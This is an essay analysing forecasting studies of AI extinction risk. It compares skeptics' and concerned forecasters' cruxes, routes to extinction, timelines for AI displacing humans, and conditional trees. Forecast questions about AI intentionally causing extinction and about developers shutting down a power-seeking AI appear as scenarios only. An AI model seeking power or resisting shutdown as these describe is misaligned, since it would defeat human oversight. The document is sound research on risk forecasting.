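| Event | Skeptics' chance of event | Concerned group's chance of event | Skeptics' forecast if it happens | Concerned group's forecast if it happens | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
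|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None assumed | – | – | 0.10% | 25% | 250 | 24.9 |
| METR finds the dangerous abilities | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% | 25 | 24 |
| AI twice kills large, growing numbers of people | 0.25% | 5% | 1.3% | 17% | 13 | 15.7 |
| World output grows by over 15% in a year by 2070 | 2% | 43% | 0.5% | 26% | 52 | 25.5 |
| Experts agree on a solution to alignment in principle | 5% | 5% | 0.10% | 2% | 20 | 1.9 |
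| Leading alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.10% | 6% | 60 | 5.9 |

When participants assumed that METR would find the abilities, the ratio between the two medians fell from 250 to 25, but the gap in percentage points barely changed. The exact ratio is unstable. When participants spent ten minutes instead of an hour on nearly the same question, they gave medians of 0.25% and 20%, a ratio of 80.

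Most of the cruxes are not stages in Carlsmith's sense, because a catastrophe can happen without them. Based on each group's median forecasts, the chance that METR finds the abilities by 2030 and a catastrophe follows is 0.01% for the skeptics, a tenth of their total risk, and about 6% for the concerned group, a quarter of theirs. Both groups therefore attribute most of the risk to futures in which METR doesn't find the abilities by 2030, so agreement on a list of warning signs is much weaker than agreement on a full decomposition.

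The alignment row suggests that the two groups' scenarios differ in structure. Both groups gave a 5% chance that the alignment problem would be solved, but a solution would cut the concerned group's median probability of catastrophe from 25% to 2% and leave the skeptics' median unchanged. If misaligned AI were a necessary stage in the skeptics' scenarios, a solution should lower their estimate too. The skeptics may have expected people to solve the problem anyway, or attributed much of the risk to something else. They may also have doubted the judgment that the problem was solved, since the concerned team would choose the experts who made it.

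Even people in the same group disagreed about whether rapid economic growth would make a catastrophe more or less likely. Of the 22 participants, 10 thought growth above 15% would make one more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, others as a sign that people had learned to control it. The concerned group split five to six. So although all of its members gave such growth at least a 15% chance and no skeptic gave it more than 11.2%, finding out who was right would probably push the two groups further apart.

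Each group's most informative crux by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the skeptics, it was whether the median XPT superforecaster would give AI extinction at least a 5% chance. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Soares and Shah, would halve their estimates. Seven of the nine skeptics who considered the question about researchers said it wouldn't affect their forecasts. The gap between the groups may therefore partly reflect whom people trust. No set of stages would capture that, because researchers changing their minds isn't a step towards or away from extinction.

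### Powerful AI and what follows

The groups agreed that *powerful AI*, defined as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of mental work, would probably arrive by 2100. The median skeptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. They disagreed about what would follow, as did forecasters in the tournament's follow-up survey and the Good Judgment project.

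Participants also forecast the year by which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics, three of whom answered "never". The skeptics expected many obstacles between powerful AI and a world that AI controls. Some important tasks might still need people, robots might lag behind software, and companies might find the technology too expensive to deploy. The skeptics gave a median 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

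People who agree about one stage may still disagree about how many steps separate it from the next. Someone who thinks powerful AI would quickly take control needs only one stage for that transition, while someone who expects centuries of robotics and regulation in between needs several.

The institute also asked both groups about the same list of mutually exclusive outcomes, three of which were routes to extinction. This list is the closest the project came to splitting extinction into the same alternative routes for both groups. The ratios below are calculated from the medians.

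| Outcome by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% | 17 |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 0.02% | 12% | 600 |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally | 0.01% | 3% | 300 |
| Sum of the three medians | 0.06% | 15.5% | 258 |

The ratio for the three routes combined is about as large as the ratio of 250 for the initial holistic forecasts. The comparison is approximate because it adds medians, and the holistic question also covered collapse. Still, if the skeptics' forecasts were low because they had overlooked routes, seeing this list should have raised them. Instead, their forecasts for the three routes add up to less than the 0.12% they gave directly.

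There is also little sign of partition dependence, which would pull forecasts toward an even split of 10% for each of the ten outcomes. The skeptics' medians for extinction were 0.03% or lower. They may have avoided the bias because they had already spent weeks thinking about AI.

The routes may also explain the alignment crux. Deliberate misuse makes up half of the skeptics' total but about 3% of the concerned group's. Someone who worries mainly about people using AI as a weapon has less to gain from AI that reliably does what its users want.

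### Longer periods and broader outcomes

The groups' forecasts were much closer for a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. Besides extinction, the set included AI halving the human population or causing average life satisfaction to fall below 4 out of 10. The skeptics gave the set a total probability of 30%, and the concerned group gave it 40%.

| Period in which a bad outcome happens | Skeptics | Concerned |
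|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The skeptics' medians add up to almost 110%. Group medians can be incoherent like this even if each member's forecasts are coherent. The medians for the three periods alone add up to 39.6% for the skeptics and 39% for the concerned group, so the groups agree almost exactly by that measure.

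Forecasts can differ less over a longer period partly because people who expect slower change may still expect it to happen eventually. Suppose two people each think there is a 30% chance of serious harm if AI displaces humans. One gives that displacement a 90% chance before 2100 and the other gives it 2%, so their forecasts of serious harm by 2100 are 27% and 0.6%. If both give displacement a 95% chance over a thousand years, both forecast a 28.5% chance of harm over that period, because they disagreed only about when displacement would happen.

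Broadening the outcome works differently, because it adds harms that both groups consider plausible. The median skeptic gave a 4% chance of a large fall in well-being from human misuse of AI by 2100, twice the concerned group's median. Adding such harms lowers the ratio between the two groups' forecasts for 2100 to 4.6, but the difference is 27.4 percentage points, more than for existential catastrophe. The ratio is also lower and the difference larger for AI killing more than 60% of humanity by 2100, to which the skeptics gave 1% and the concerned group 32%.

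The 30% and 40% therefore can't show that dividing the future into periods closed the gap over existential catastrophe. The institute changed the outcome and the deadline as well as the structure of the question, so participants could give these answers and still disagree about extinction by 2100 as much as before. A better test would be to ask both groups about extinction alone, in each period, and compare the totals with their holistic forecasts for the whole thousand years.

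The results suggest that timing matters a lot. A forecaster who expects AI to take centuries to gain control can believe that it will probably cause great harm and still give a tiny probability of that happening before 2100. She may be treating "all of this happens before 2100" as an extra stage, while a concerned forecaster assumes it.

### Arguments with many steps

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group put more weight on theoretical arguments with several logical steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting. The people who trusted long arguments gave the high estimates, which may seem to contradict the idea that long chains produce low ones.

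But people can trust a long argument without multiplying the probabilities of its steps. Someone who judges the chain as a whole may overestimate its probability, as people did in the laboratory, while a skeptic who counts every step as another chance to be wrong will give a lower number. On this reading, the two groups assess the same chain differently.

However, the skeptics may not have been multiplying probabilities at all. According to one concerned participant's summary, they thought that long arguments built on vague concepts have often been wrong. A forecaster can discount an argument for that reason without assigning a probability to any step.

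General distrust also seems too weak to explain the skeptics' numbers. Suppose a skeptic thinks the risk is 20%, as the concerned group does, if their argument is right, and zero if it is wrong. If nine out of ten such arguments fail, her forecast should be 2%. To reach the skeptics' 0.12%, she would have to give the argument a 0.6% chance of being right, and she would need specific objections to justify that.

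The project's two groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would stay difficult, and how well society would respond. Both groups recognised these as stages in an extinction scenario, and all four had also come up in the XPT teams' rationales.

A deeper disagreement may underlie these four. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, so rapid extinction seemed unlikely to them from the start. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans spread and large mammals disappeared from most continents. These starting points could influence forecasts for every stage, as well as a forecast made without stages. That would also help explain why people who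 gave higher risks for AI in the XPT tended to give higher risks for other threats.

It isn't clear that the two groups have different attitudes to theory in general. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the concerned participants might reason this way only about AI. One suggested that the difference comes from each group's position in the debate, because skeptics can point out that AI has never caused anything like extinction, while people who expect a break with history need an argument for it. Another replied that this doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable. The institute wants to test whether the same difference appears in other debates.

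### Conditional trees

The collaboration asked people about shared cruxes but not about how each person connected them. In another project, from May 2022 to October 2023, the institute tried to identify those connections through interviews. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each.

Each person gave a probability of extinction from AI by 2100. They then named events, usually at three successive dates, that would change it, and gave a new probability for each. The result is a *conditional tree*, which splits on whether each event happens, with a forecast of extinction at the end of each branch. Unlike in Carlsmith's chain, extinction remains possible on every branch, including those where none of the events happen.

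The researchers turned the interviewees' events into 75 questions, some of them very similar. Eight superforecasters, who had all taken part in the adversarial collaboration, made quick forecasts on the full set. They then spent longer on 13 questions, two of which came from a public forecasting website. Eleven concerned experts each answered a random selection of the 13.

Fifteen of the 21 experts chose events directly related to alignment for their trees, and ten chose concrete harms from AI. But trees with the same theme could still differ, since one expert might look for signs that powerful misaligned AI already exists and another for signs that developers are ignoring safety. McCaslin and colleagues don't measure how similar the trees were overall, and their interviewers usually traced only one plausible path with each person. The sample was also skewed towards worried experts, with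 13 putting the risk above 10% and only one putting it below 1%.

The experts' reasoning seems to have varied a lot. Before the main survey, five colleagues who knew the views of concerned experts well tried to predict which questions these experts would find informative. For events by 2030, their predicted rankings tended strongly to be the reverse of the experts' own. A question picked at random from the bottom half of the preliminary rankings came second among the experts. Only four to six experts answered each question, so chance could explain some of this, but the results don't support the idea that worried experts share one standard tree.

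The experts and superforecasters gave four of the 13 questions almost opposite rankings. Whether an aligned AGI would exist by 2070 was the most informative question for the experts but only the seventh most informative for the superforecasters. If there was none, the experts' risk estimate rose to 1.5 times its previous level on average, while the superforecasters' fell to 0.8 times. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters pictured a world with no AGI at all. If the experts pictured a misaligned AGI, the two groups put the same event in different places in their trees. However, none of the differences between questions within either group was statistically significant.

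The last part of the study came closest to a full decomposition. Seven of the superforecasters considered four events:

- AI systems deny many people access to things like their money or the vote by 2030.
- Experts conclude by 2030 that someone could cheaply make a pathogen capable of causing extinction.
- AI accidentally kills more than a million people by 2050, and the world responds badly.
- Developers have to shut down an expensive AI by 2050 because it seeks power.

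The forecasters gave a probability for each of the 16 possible combinations and a probability of extinction under each. A spreadsheet showed them the total probability of extinction their answers implied. This mattered because many of them had at first given incoherent conditional forecasts, in which extinction together with some other event was more likely than extinction alone.

The superforecasters' combined answers implied a 0.94% chance of extinction, almost four times the average of 0.25% in the earlier survey. But only two of the seven changed their overall forecasts, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. They did so more than six months after the first survey, so the reason could be news about AI rather than working through a tree.

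The researchers' method of combining the answers also raised the total. They averaged the probabilities of the combinations and the forecasts of extinction separately, then multiplied the averages. If the other five forecasters kept their earlier forecasts, the seven individual totals averaged at most about 0.8%.

The researchers gave this exercise only to the superforecasters because it took so much work. If the concerned experts had also filled in the 16 combinations, the researchers could have compared the gap between the two groups' implied totals with the gap between their holistic forecasts.
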